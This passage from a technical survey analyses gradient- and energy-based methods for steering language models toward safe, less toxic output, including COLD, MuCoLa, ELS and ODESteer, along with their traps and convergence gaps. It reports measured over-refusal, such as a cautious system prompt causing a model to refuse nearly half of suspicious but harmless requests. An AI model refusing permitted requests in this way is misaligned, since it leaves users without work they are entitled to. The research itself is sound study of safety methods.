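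If the passage has not settled after 250 steps, MuCoLa returns the most probable passage among those that appeared at least five times. If no passage did, it starts again. If the restarts also fail, it returns an ordinary sample from the unsteered model, even if that sample violates the limits and is the kind of text the search was supposed to prevent.

### Low energy and garbled text

MuCoLa projects at every step because, in preliminary experiments by Kumar and colleagues, most of the low-energy solutions found without projection were garbled text. The language model and the classifier had been trained only on real embeddings, so their scores at points between those embeddings were unreliable, and gradient descent reached low energies there.

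This failure differs from a local minimum because the searches did reach low energy, but the energy function wrongly scored garbled text as good. Comparing the energy of the result with that of a passage known to be good distinguishes the two failures. If the good passage has lower energy, the search got stuck, and noise or a restart may help. If the garbled result has lower energy, a better search would only find more garbled text. The robot whose goal lay too close to an obstacle had this second problem.

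Projection removes errors that arise between word embeddings, but the energy function can still score real words wrongly. When Kumar and colleagues steered 50-token passages toward positive sentiment, many ended in repetition. These endings had low energy because language models often give repeated phrases unusually high probability. Kumar and colleagues propose adding a term to the energy that penalises repetition.

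It is sometimes hard to tell whether the search missed a solution or none existed. Kumar and colleagues asked MuCoLa for positive text containing a word usually found in negative text, or the reverse, and it failed about 90% of the time. They concluded that the two requirements were usually incompatible. But people easily write sentences like "the film was not awful at all", so the search may also have missed solutions that existed.

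### Whether the samplers reach their intended distribution

Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, showed that neither COLD nor MuCoLa samples from its intended distribution, even with unlimited steps. COLD samples from a distribution over soft tokens, which can be very different from the one over real words. MuCoLa fails because the gradients at real words do not determine how those words' energies compare.

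In the two-token example, for instance, we can add 3x² − 2x³ to the energy without changing the gradient at either token, because this function rises from 0 to 1 between them but has zero slope at both. Token 1 is now much worse than token 0, with an energy of 1.16 against 0.36, but MuCoLa's update is unchanged and still favours token 1. Choosing the most probable passage at the end partly corrects this error, but only among passages that the search has visited.

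Du and colleagues checked the argument on a small artificial language whose only tokens were −1 and +1, where they could calculate the correct distribution exactly. COLD's distribution was far off, while MuCoLa's came close at some step sizes but never matched the correct one. With GPT-2, MuCoLa's energy fell, then levelled off at the wrong value.

Their own samplers move only between real words. For each token, the first sampler scores possible replacements by adding a distance penalty to the energy change predicted by the gradient, then draws one at random, favouring low scores. It then compares the actual energies and accepts or rejects the change, which corrects the error in the example above. Du and colleagues proved that without this check, for a simple class of energies, the time needed to approach the final distribution grows at least as fast as e^(c/2α) as the step size α shrinks,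 where c is a constant. If c is 1, halving α from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies this factor by about 150. The two-token trap recurs here because a search with tiny steps hardly ever changes a word.

In a test that asked GPT-2 for restaurant reviews about a given type of food, MuCoLa succeeded 58% of the time, with a perplexity of 33. The first sampler succeeded 96% of the time. Combining it with a second sampler that changes one word at a time raised the success rate to 99%, with a perplexity of 5.2. The test used only 140 sentences per method and did not measure toxicity, but the gap is large. A correct sampler can still be slow. Once sentences had formed, the first sampler proposed changing at most one word at a time, and about 15% of its proposals changed nothing.

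### Larger moves and several starts

Qin and colleagues argued for continuous search because a discrete method called Mix-and-Match tended to get stuck near the story ending it was meant to rewrite. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, concluded instead that continuous search makes changes too small to explore well. The two findings are compatible because Mix-and-Match changed one word at a time without using gradients, whereas Pynadath and Zhang's discrete method, DAB, uses gradients and can change the whole response in one step.

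DAB starts from a response the model wrote normally. The gradient of the constraint score indicates which replacement words should help at each position, and DAB samples one word for each position. The model then rewrites the response from left to right, with a penalty on words whose embeddings are far from those of the sampled words. DAB repeats this process and keeps the response that best meets the constraint. It never rounds a vector to a word. The text stays fluent because the model writes each version.

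Pynadath and Zhang compared DAB most closely with BOLT, which Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, had designed to speed up this kind of search by tuning continuous adjustments to the model's logits. Over 50 steps BOLT changed fewer and fewer words and its text became less fluent, while DAB kept changing words and stayed fluent. They also ran all four methods on 1,000 prompts from the same collection that Kumar and colleagues had used:

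| Method | Average worst toxicity score per prompt | Predicted toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.266 | 10.2% | 38.9 |
| MuCoLa | 0.269 | 7.6% | 58.0 |
| BOLT | 0.264 | 6.8% | 27.3 |
| DAB | 0.211 | 6.8% | 25.6 |

DAB had clearly lower worst-case toxicity scores than BOLT, but the two tied on the share of toxic text. They were about equally fluent. DAB's perplexity was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error, and a classifier trained to judge grammar rated BOLT's text a little higher. Compared with BOLT, moving between real words helped safety more clearly than it helped fluency.

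Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of noise as an escape method in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*. Their method, SEA, applies COLD's kind of search to Llama 3 models, with an energy that combines fluency and the score of a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. SEA computes the energy at real words but keeps the underlying logits continuous between steps, so small moves add up instead of being lost to projection. On 520 harmful requests, it cut the harmful responses of a model with one billion parameters from 66.0% to 5.6%. Generating 64 responses and keeping the one with the best score left 43.9% harmful. This alternative uses no gradient, so it can't get trapped, but it can only choose from what the model already writes. If 1% of a model's responses to a request are safe, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including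 a safe one.

Yuan and colleagues then removed parts of SEA one at a time and measured the share of harmful responses:

| Version of SEA | Four starts | One start |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| No noise | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Random logits as the starting point | 4.0% | 11.7% |
| No reward in the energy | 19.6% | 31.2% |

With four starts, removing the noise added only six harmful responses out of 520, which could be chance. Going from four starts to one added 42. For this model, then, restarts helped much more than noise, although some of their benefit may come from having four results to choose from. Random starts did slightly better than starts from the model's own response. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it is hard to reach a good region from a harmful response, which fits the idea of a trap. But the random starts also ended with a worse average reward, so the safer responses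 were not the ones with the best energy. Most surprisingly, SEA removed more than half of the harmful responses even without any safety term in the energy (last row). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the random motion, which would mean that much of SEA's benefit does not come from following a safety gradient.

Some recent work optimises the prompt instead of the response. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the input embeddings without access to the model's logits, and the model then generates text as usual. This avoids converting a soft response into words, so a rounding step can't garble the output, but the optimised embeddings affect the text less directly.

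## RE-Control and Energy Landscape Steering: descending a learned energy

RE-Control and Energy Landscape Steering (ELS) act while the model writes, unlike COLD and MuCoLa, which rework a whole passage many times. At each token, RE-Control and ELS move the activation a few steps along the gradient of a small neural network. That network is nonlinear and learns its score from earlier activations, so the score can have unintended local minima and flat regions.

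### RE-Control: climbing a value function

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced RE-Control in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*. They treat the language model as a system that an outside signal can control, with the random choice of each token as the noise. The signal is a vector u that they add to the last layer's activation just before the model computes its logits.

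A reward model scores only finished responses, so it gives no guidance halfway through a sentence. Kong and colleagues fill the gap with a value function V, a network of two or three layers that estimates the final reward from the current activation s. V should satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s now) = average of V(s next) over the possible next tokens

At the last token, V should equal the reward. If the next token has a 0.7 probability of leading to a state worth 2 and a 0.3 probability of leading to a state worth −1, the current state is worth 1.1. For training, the model writes several responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then adjusts V so that its estimate at each token matches its estimate one token later. This takes a lot of data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports 349,000 prompts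 for one dataset.

During writing, u starts at zero for each token, and RE-Control repeats this update n times:

u ← u + α∇V(s + u)

Climbing V is the same as descending the energy −V. Kong and colleagues look for a somewhat better activation close to the original one, rather than the global optimum. They keep u small by limiting the step size α and the number of steps.

The RE-Control experiments used chat models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 compared 300 responses with the human-preferred answers in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. It favoured the unsteered Vicuna-7B in 57.6% of cases, the same model with a fixed steering vector in 64.3%, and RE-Control in 75.6%. With Llama-3-8B on a second dataset, the figures were 56.3%, 57.0% and 71.0%. The score behind a fixed vector has no traps, so if RE-Control does get trapped, its other advantages over this fixed vector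 outweigh the loss. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the fixed vector came from activations at the end of the prompt, while V was trained on whole responses.

### More steps, worse text

Kong and colleagues also varied the number of steps on 1,000 prompts. The average reward rose, fell and rose again, which they interpret as the activation escaping one local minimum and moving toward another. This is the closest the work on RE-Control comes to reporting trapping, but the curve does not establish that it occurred. Gradient ascent with small steps never lowers V, so it can leave a local peak of V only by overshooting. The curve also plots the reward of the finished text rather than V, so V may have climbed throughout while the reward fell. V was trained on activations of the unsteered model, and steering moves the activation away from those. In the same experiment, coherence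 and diversity (a measure of how little the text repeats itself) dropped to nearly zero, which Kong and colleagues take as a sign of over-optimisation, in which the score improves while the text gets worse.

*Pref-CTRL*, a successor to RE-Control, takes 100 steps per token. The average reward peaked at that number and declined with more steps. Extra steps would not move an activation that had settled in a local optimum, so its text would stay the same. At least some activations must therefore have still been moving after 100 steps, in directions that no longer improved the reward.

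*Pref-CTRL* keeps RE-Control's update and changes only how V learns. One new training term ranks a preferred response above a rejected one, and another keeps V's score for the model's own response close to its score for the preferred one. On the second dataset, with a Llama model as judge, the two terms together raised Vicuna-7B's win rate from 66.8% to 73.5%. With GPT-5.1 as judge, it rose only from 53.5% to 53.7%. The ranking term constrains only which of two activations should score higher, not the rest of the landscape, and using it alone sometimes lowered the win rate. On the harmlessness data, the win rate under one judge fell from 85.4% to 82.5%.

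Entesari and colleagues describe a related danger, oversteering, in which a large push moves activations away from those the model naturally produces and distorts its word choice. RE-Control limits the length of u, but this is only a crude safeguard because two vectors of equal length can change the token probabilities by very different amounts. Their method, MISVO, penalises half the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the original probabilities. If two tokens each have probability ½, raising one logit by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives a penalty of 0.5. MISVO also replaces V with the rewards of complete sampled responses. This removes V's errors but not the reward model's, and it requires many full responses for each prompt.

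### How ELS learns its energy

ELS, the method of Jiang and colleagues, starts from 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, drawn from a collection of medical safety questions. The unsteered model answers them all, and a search for stock refusal phrases sorts the answers. Whether an answer counts as good depends on the request:

| | Model complies | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Good | Bad |
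| Harmful request | Bad | Good |

Each layer of the language model then gets its own energy network, a stack of four hidden layers that turns an activation into a single number. The networks learn from a contrastive loss, which compares one good activation g with several bad ones b₁, b₂ and so on:

L = −log [ e^(−E(g)/τ) / ( e^(−E(g)/τ) + e^(−E(b₁)/τ) + e^(−E(b₂)/τ) + … ) ]

The constant τ is 0.1. If g has energy 0 and a single bad activation has energy 0.2, the loss is 0.127. If the bad activation's energy rises to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.007. Adding the same amount to every energy doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the differences between energies.

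Jiang and colleagues keep the layers whose networks best separate held-out examples. As the model generates text, ELS moves the activation at each of these layers against the gradient of that layer's energy. The main description has one gradient step per token, but the settings in the appendix range from 3 to 12 steps, so the activation can move further toward a minimum than the main description suggests.

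### Results, and the failures that remain

Jiang and colleagues tested ELS on 264 harmless requests that sound suspicious and 512 harmful ones. The table shows the share of each set that the model answered before and after steering.

| Model | Suspicious but harmless | Harmful | Steps per token | Layers steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8% → 78.4% | 1.6% → 2.5% | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 82.6% | 10.7% → 9.4% | 3 | 15 |
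| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.5% → 97.2% | 61.5% → 54.7% | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% → 80.6% | 28.3% → 23.9% | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1% → 84.8% | 20.1% → 18.9% | 3 | 20 |

Scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the clearer advantage of ELS over AdaSteer, a rival steering method, was in safety. AdaSteer reached 81.1% on the suspicious requests, only about four requests fewer than ELS, but it raised compliance with harmful requests to 13.5%.

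The weakest result is on Qwen3-1.7B. Steering stopped the model from answering about 35 of the 512 harmful requests and left about 280. It is tempting to picture those 280 activations sitting in local minima, but several other causes would produce the same number:

- The steps may be too few or too short. ELS steers only three layers of this model.
- The energy may be wrong. In the appendix, Jiang and colleagues give as an example of a harmless training prompt a question about how to infiltrate a network and distribute patients' private health data. Either the label or the example is a mistake.
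- Later layers may undo the change, or the change may be too small to alter the chosen word.
- The text already written may pull the next activation back toward compliance.
- The scoring may be off. An answer with no refusal phrase counts as compliance, even if it is useless to an attacker.

Some of the evidence narrows the possible explanations. A cautious system prompt (standing instructions placed before the request) cut Qwen3-1.7B's harmful compliance to 33.0%, so the model could refuse many of the harmful requests it still complied with under ELS. The prompt also made it refuse nearly half of the suspicious but harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jiang and colleagues tried between 1 and 20 steps per token, and the benefit levelled off after a few, so a shortage of steps is an unlikely explanation for that model. However, a plateau would look the same whether the activations had reached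 a good minimum, a bad minimum or a flat region. Training the energy on general jailbreak prompts instead of medical ones also changed little, with compliance going from 82.6% to 83.7% on suspicious requests and from 9.4% to 10.7% on harmful ones.

### Two valleys and the pass between them

The labels in ELS create another difficulty, because no linear energy can fit them. Suppose one coordinate of an activation, a, is positive when the request appears harmful, and another, r, is positive when the model is about to refuse. The good states are those where a and r have the same sign. A linear energy has the same average over the good points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as over the bad points (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it can't make both good points lower than both bad ones. The simplest energy that works is E = −a·r, which has one valley for refusing harmful requests, another for answering harmless ones,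 and a saddle at (0, 0).

A gradient step of size 0.1 changes a to a + 0.1r and r to r + 0.1a. Suppose a jailbreak has the model complying firmly, at a = 0.8 and r = −1. The first step moves the activation to (0.7, −0.92), and after 11 steps a is just below zero while r is still about −0.57. The energy has fallen at every step, from 0.8 to roughly 0, but the activation has crossed into the valley for harmless requests, so the model keeps complying. If the jailbreak had started at a = 1 and r = −0.8, the same rule would have led to a refusal. If it had started at a = 1 and r = −1, the activation would have moved straight toward the saddle and stopped there.

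So descending this energy can make a request look harmless instead of making the model refuse it. This is not trapping, since the energy keeps falling. Real activations may not separate into two such coordinates, and Jiang and colleagues did not test for this effect, but it would fit the Qwen3-1.7B result. If that model treated the training prompts as it did the test prompts, about 70% of its good responses were answers to harmless requests and only 30% were refusals.

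### What the convergence proof leaves open

Jiang and colleagues argue mathematically that ELS turns bad states into good ones. Training gives good examples lower energy than bad ones. A small enough step against the gradient lowers the energy unless the gradient is zero. Repeated steps therefore end at a local minimum, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the local minima are the good states.

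The second claim holds for small steps, but the last does not follow from the first. The loss only compares energies at the training examples, so it does not constrain the energy at points between them or which way the energy slopes.

Consider the energy

E(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x

The energy has minima near −1.04, where it is −0.31, and near 0.96, where it is 0.29, separated by a hump at about 0.08. If a good training example is at −1.04 and a bad one is at 0.5, where the energy is 0.71, the loss with τ = 0.1 is about 0.00004, so this energy is almost perfect by the training objective. The slope at the bad example is −1.2, so steering from there with a step size of 0.1 moves the point to 0.62, then 0.74, then 0.85, and it settles near 0.96. Every step lowers the energy, as the theorem guarantees, but from the first step the point moves away from the good example.

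The bad example could even be at 0.96 itself. The loss would still be only 0.0025, so training would barely reshape the landscape, and steering would not move the activation at all.

The restriction to small steps also matters, because the proof uses only the slope and curvature at the starting point. At 0.5 the curvature is −1, so a calculation from the slope and curvature alone predicts that a step of any size lowers the energy. But a step size of 2 lands at 2.9, where the energy is about 56.

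### Flat regions

Steering can also stall without a local minimum. Many classifiers end in a sigmoid function, which converts a raw score z into a probability p between 0 and 1. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999, or 250 times smaller. If p is the probability that an activation is unsafe, and steering descends p itself, the gradient with respect to z becomes very small as p approaches 1. With z as the only variable and a step size of 1, an activation at p = 0.9 needs 14 steps to get below 0.5, while one at p = 0.999 needs about 1,000. A limit of 12 steps per token would leave the second activation almost where it started, so it would look trapped.

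Using the raw score z as the energy avoids this problem, since its slope does not shrink in the same way. ELS similarly takes its energy from a linear final layer with no sigmoid. But the network's inner layers can still make this energy nearly flat in places, and the contrastive loss does not penalise flatness once the good and bad examples are far enough apart in energy.

Jiang and colleagues, in the caption to a plot of Qwen3-14B's activations, describe the boundary between harmful and harmless activations as the place where the energy gradient vanishes. A classifier's boundary is normally just the set of points where the score equals some threshold, and with a sigmoid the slope is steepest there. If the gradient did vanish at the boundary, ELS could stall before crossing it. For example, the energy E(x) = x³ is lower for a good example at x = −1 than for a bad one at x = 1, but its slope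 is zero at x = 0. Descent from 1 with a step size of 0.1 reaches 0.19 after 12 steps and 0.03 after 100, and never crosses 0.

The remark is probably a slip. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two while keeping neighbouring points together, so it can't show where a gradient in the original space is zero. The good results on Llama-3.1-8B also suggest that many activations get across.

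### Are minima rare in high dimensions?

A common objection to worries about local minima is that they come from picturing functions in only one or two dimensions. At a local minimum, the function has to curve upward in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a critical point in 10 dimensions would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a minimum. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance would be about 1 in 10¹²³³. Nearly every critical point would be a saddle, and a small disturbance would be enough to escape it, as with Khatib's robot.

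There is support for this, but for other landscapes. *Statistics of Critical Points of Gaussian Fields on Large-Dimensional Spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2007) derived a version of it for random functions. *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization* (Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) found a matching pattern in the training losses of small neural networks. In both cases, critical points with high values were mostly saddles, while those with low values curved upward in nearly all directions. Because descent moves toward low values, it could still end in a minimum even on these landscapes, though the results suggest that the minimum would be a fairly good one.

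Unlike a training loss, which is a function of a network's weights, the energy in ELS is a function of the network's input, with the weights fixed. It is also not random. Its shape comes from 2,000 labelled responses, and it may depend strongly on only a few directions. If so, high dimension alone doesn't guarantee that descent will avoid the wrong minimum. For example, adding the squares of 4,095 further variables to the energy with minima at −1.04 and 0.96 gives a function with 4,096 dimensions that still has exactly two minima, and descent from x = 0.5 still ends at the wrong one.

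Saddles are also more harmful here than in robotics. The robot beside a point obstacle needed about 32 steps for a small error to grow large enough to carry it away from the saddle. ELS allows Llama-3.1-8B only three steps before the model picks a token, so a delay at a saddle may be enough to produce the wrong word.

### How to measure trapping directly

Kong and colleagues, *Pref-CTRL* and Jiang and colleagues report rewards, win rates and compliance, but none measures whether activations settle in a bad local minimum. Measuring this looks feasible, because each energy network for Llama-3.1-8B has only about 12 million weights, compared with 8 billion in the language model.

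An experimenter could test for trapping by taking the harmful requests that still succeed under ELS, holding the text fixed, and continuing the descent at one token until the gradient is close to zero. If the gradient never gets that small, the original run was too short. If it does, the curvature at the resting point distinguishes a minimum from a saddle or a flat region. Comparing the activation's energy with that of known good activations at the same layer would then show whether the activation is trapped or the energy function is wrong, as with MuCoLa's garbled text. A trapped activation would also return to the same point after small random pushes. The experimenter would also have to replace the stuck activation with a lower-energy one and let the model continue writing. If the model still answers the harmful request, the local minimum did not cause the failure.

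## ODESteer and PID steering: step size, overshoot and oscillation

ELS computes its energy with a neural network, so the energy can have many unintended minima. ODESteer, the method of Zhao and colleagues, follows the gradient of a much simpler score. They argue that this score rises all along the path, so steering must carry an activation into the desirable region and keep it there. Their argument has a gap, but the score is simple enough to work out where an activation could get stuck.

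### Steering as movement along a path

A differential equation can describe a moving point by giving its velocity v(a) at every position a. Euler's method traces the path approximately: compute the velocity, move in a straight line for a short time, and compute the velocity again. If the whole movement lasts for a time T and uses only one step, the result is

new a = a + T · v(a)

This is ordinary activation steering with strength T. With a fixed vector, ten smaller steps reach the same point as one full step because the velocity is the same everywhere. When the velocity depends on the activation, a single straight step drifts away from the true path.

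Suppose a score depends only on the direction of a two-dimensional activation and is highest when the activation points straight up. The activation starts with length 1, pointing right, and moves at speed 1 toward higher scores. Following the exact path for a time of 1 turns it by 57 degrees and leaves its length unchanged. Covering the same time in one Euler step turns it by 45 degrees and stretches it to 1.41. Ten equal steps turn it by 56 degrees and stretch it only to 1.05.

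### The score that ODESteer climbs

ODESteer's barrier function is the logarithm of a ratio of densities:

h(a) = log( density of good activations at a / density of bad activations at a )

h is 0 where good and bad activations are equally dense, and about 1.1 where good ones are three times as dense. Older methods estimate the density ratio with a linear function, but ODESteer also uses products of pairs of coordinates. The energy −a·r, which gave ELS one valley for refusing harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones, is one such product.

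An activation with 4,096 coordinates has more than eight million pairwise products of its coordinates. Zhao and colleagues therefore scale each activation to length 1, compress the products into 8,000 random combinations, and fit a logistic classifier to those. This is much simpler than training a neural network.

The velocity is the gradient of h divided by its length, so the activation always moves at speed 1. ODESteer takes ten Euler steps of length T/10. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, T is between 4 and 6, so each step is about 0.5 long. For Falcon-7B, T is between 20 and 23.

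### Where the guarantee fails

Zhao and colleagues rely on a result from control theory, according to which, if h increases at every state, every path eventually enters the region where h is at least 0 and stays there. In this form, the condition is too weak to guarantee this even where it holds, because the increases can shrink. For example, if h starts at −1 and rises by 0.25, then by half as much at each later step, it never gets above −0.5.

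The condition also fails wherever the gradient is zero. Zhao and colleagues write the gradient as a sum of the features' derivatives, weighted by the classifier's weights. They argue that it can be zero only if all the weights or all the derivatives are zero, which almost never happens. But the terms can also cancel. With the features a and a² and the weights 2 and −1, h is 2a − a². At a = 1 the features' derivatives are 1 and 2, so the gradient is 2·1 − 1·2 = 0.

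ODESteer claims only that h increases "almost everywhere", which is true of any nonconstant polynomial. The critical points fill no volume, so a random starting point will almost certainly have a nonzero gradient. The path from that point can still lead to a critical point, and in the example every path leads to the one at a = 1.

Scaling activations to length 1 makes critical points unavoidable. If the gradient takes the scaling into account, h depends only on an activation's direction, so it is a function on a sphere. Any smooth function on a sphere has a highest and a lowest point, and its gradient is zero at both. Ignoring length probably loses little information. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured activation lengths in four models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B, and found that after the first few layers, lengths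 typically varied by less than 9% within a layer.

The lowest point does little harm because paths lead away from it. Steering is supposed to reach the highest point, so stopping there is not trapping. A lower peak could trap an activation, but ODESteer's score is quadratic, so the sphere can have at most one such peak. This limit does not apply to the energy networks in ELS.

For example, let x be one coordinate of an activation of length 1, and let

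h = x² + 0.5x − 0.7

The function h has its highest peak, 0.8, at x = 1 and a lower peak, −0.2, at x = −1. Between them, h is lowest at x = −0.25. An activation that starts at x = −0.5 climbs to the lower peak and stays outside the desirable region. If the constant were −0.3 instead of −0.7, the lower peak would be 0.2, and stopping there would satisfy the condition.

High dimension helps random starting points reach the highest point, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction almost always has x between −0.05 and 0.05, which is on the side that leads there. Bad activations are not random, though, and could cluster near the lower peak.

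Zhao and colleagues followed 100 bad activations from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and found that h increased along their paths. This is evidence against trapping over the distances ODESteer uses, because h would have levelled off if the activations had become trapped at a peak.

Even the point with the highest ratio may be a bad place to stop, because the ratio can be large where both densities are tiny. A region with densities of 0.001 and 0.00001 has a ratio of 100, so it scores higher than one with densities of 0.5 and 0.01, which has a ratio of 50, even though the first region contains hardly any good activations. Zhao and colleagues found that text quality can get worse when T is too large.

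### Why steps of fixed length never settle

Plain gradient steps shrink near a maximum because the gradient does, but ODESteer's steps keep their full length. For example, on h = −x², which has its maximum at 0, a point that starts at x = 1.23 and takes steps of 0.5 moves to 0.73 and 0.23. It then alternates between −0.27 and 0.23 forever, which engineers call chattering.

Plain gradient ascent on the same function settles at any step size below 1, the 2/c limit that applied to Khatib's robot. With a normalized gradient, the ascent doesn't settle at any step size. With steps of 0.05, it ends up alternating between 0.03 and −0.02, and shorter steps only make the jumps smaller.

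On a narrow ridge, chattering can also use up most of the movement. Let

h = −(100x² + y²)/2

This function curves 100 times as sharply across the ridge as along it. From x = 0.25 and y = 2, a step of length 0.5 moves the point to x = −0.25 and y = 1.96. After ten steps, the point has travelled a distance of 5, but y has only fallen to about 1.63. The exact path reaches the top after a distance of about 2.2.

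Normalizing the gradient also helps on the flat stretches that could stall ELS and near saddles, because even a tiny gradient produces a full step. But it moves an activation that is already good as far as a bad one.

Dalili and colleagues measured how much this can matter using their method, COBRAS, which also takes steps in a normalized direction but shortens them when the activation already points toward the good examples. With COBRAS, 63.6% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's TruthfulQA answers were both truthful and informative. Without the shortening, this fell to 34.3%, mainly because fewer answers were informative. Longer steps caused part of the loss, but when the researchers reduced all the steps to the original average length, the score recovered only to 50.4%.

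### How much the repeated steps add

Zhao and colleagues compared ODESteer with two simpler methods. One is a linear probe, which uses the same kind of classifier without the products, so its direction is fixed. The other uses ODESteer's nonlinear score but takes only one step. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative.

| Model | Unsteered | Linear probe | One nonlinear step | Ten nonlinear steps |
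|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.0 | 34.7 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 46.4 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 |

On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the nonlinear score added 7.7 points and the repeated steps added 1.1. The results varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs, so the 1.1 points alone would be weak evidence that repeated steps help. They probably do, because ten steps also beat one on the other two models, and on tests of helpfulness and toxicity for all three. But most of the benefit comes from choosing a direction that suits the activation. A single step can't chatter and can hardly get trapped, so someone worried about trapping could take one step instead of ten and lose little of the benefit.

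Two further tests suggest that chattering was not a serious problem at these strengths. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of steps from 1 to 20 with T fixed, scores rose slightly and then levelled off. A more accurate solver, which computes the direction four times per step, raised scores by at most 0.6 points. If activations had often been jumping across a ridge, shorter steps should have helped more.

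The COBRAS results are similar. Going from one step to ten raised its TruthfulQA score from 64.6% to 68.5% on LLaMA-3.1-8B, but only from 64.6% to 65.0% on Mistral-7B. On Falcon-7B, two steps did slightly better than ten.

ODESteer's lead over fixed vectors is less certain. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues reported a score of 63.2% for ODESteer and 51.7% for a fixed vector computed as the difference between average activations. When Dalili and colleagues reran both methods, the scores were 62.5% and 61.0%, a gap within the variation between runs. On Falcon-7B, ODESteer scored 32.1% and the fixed vector 37.9%. The results probably changed because Dalili and colleagues tried several strengths for the fixed vector, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe such a search only for two other baselines. ODESteer still reduced toxicity more than the fixed vector on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

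Dalili and colleagues also found that ODESteer, trained on TruthfulQA, lowered a LLaMA model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 48.7% to 20.4%. The fixed vector lowered it more, to 15.8%, so a nonlinear score with traps can't be the main cause of the drop. A gate that weakens steering on prompts far from the training examples restored ODESteer's accuracy to 49.5%, but lowered its TruthfulQA performance by 4.3 points. This suggests that the steering was harmful because it acted on prompts where the score had little meaning.

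### PID steering: correcting the error that remains

Control engineers have long dealt with overshoot and oscillation in machines that correct their own errors. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies these engineers' standard tool, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, to steering.

The error r(k) is the difference at layer k between the average activation of examples with the wanted behaviour and that of examples without it. PID steering computes the vector for that layer as

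u(k) = Kp · r(k) + Ki · [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + Kd · [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

- The proportional term pushes in proportion to the current error.
- The integral term adds up the errors of earlier layers, so a small error that persists eventually produces a large push.
- The derivative term weakens the push when the error is already falling quickly.

Nguyen and colleagues show that several common steering methods use only the proportional term. These methods leave a steady-state error because each layer can add a new disturbance and the correction shrinks with the error. Suppose the error is a single number that starts at 1, and each layer multiplies what remains after steering by 0.9 and then adds 0.1. Without steering, the error stays at 1. With Kp = 0.5, it settles at about 0.18, where as much error is added at each layer as is removed.

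An integral term with Ki = 0.2 removes this remainder because its sum keeps growing as long as the error is positive. But the sum is still large when the error reaches zero, so the steering continues in the same direction and overshoots. The error passes zero at the third layer, reaches −0.31 at the fifth, and stays within about 0.05 of zero from the tenth layer on. In steering toward refusal, overshoot would push activations beyond the typical refusal, although later layers could correct this.

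Nguyen and colleagues observed all three patterns in a randomly initialized 150-layer model and in a trained Qwen model with three billion parameters. With proportional steering, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought the error to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot. They also proved, for a simplified version of the error, that the derivative term never makes the first overshoot larger.

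They then steered two models away from toxicity on 1,000 prompts. A classifier judged how much of the output was toxic:

| Model | Unsteered | Proportional only | Full PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |

Most of the reduction came from the proportional term. The further gain on Llama3-8B, about half a percentage point, is roughly as large as the variation between runs. Overshoot also seems to have caused problems in practice, since a high Ki combined with a low Kp made the results unstable. A derivative gain of only 0.01 to 0.05 largely fixed this.

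PID steering uses feedback only while computing the steering vectors from example prompts. Each layer's vector is then fixed, so it does not respond to errors on a new prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a controller that does respond, by measuring the activation at each layer and adjusting the steering.

Depth also limits how well PID steering works, because the integral term needs several layers to build up. *Closing the Loop* (2026) adapts the method to a music model with only 12 layers, which required a higher integral gain. In my example above, a 12-layer model would barely have had enough layers to recover from the overshoot.

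### Feedback from one token to the next

Other controllers correct errors over time instead of over layers. A proportional controller can't remove the steady-state error simply by pushing harder, as *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves for a simple linear model of steering in diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text in stages. From one stage to the next, the error e becomes

new e = (γ − b · Kp) · e + c

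Here γ is the share of the measured property that persists, b is the effect of steering, and c is a constant representing the model's tendency to return to its usual behaviour. The error settles only if γ − b · Kp lies between −1 and 1. If γ is 1, Kp must be below 2/b, which is the same as the step-size condition with the gain as the step size and b as the curvature. Within the stable range, the remaining error is always more than half of c.

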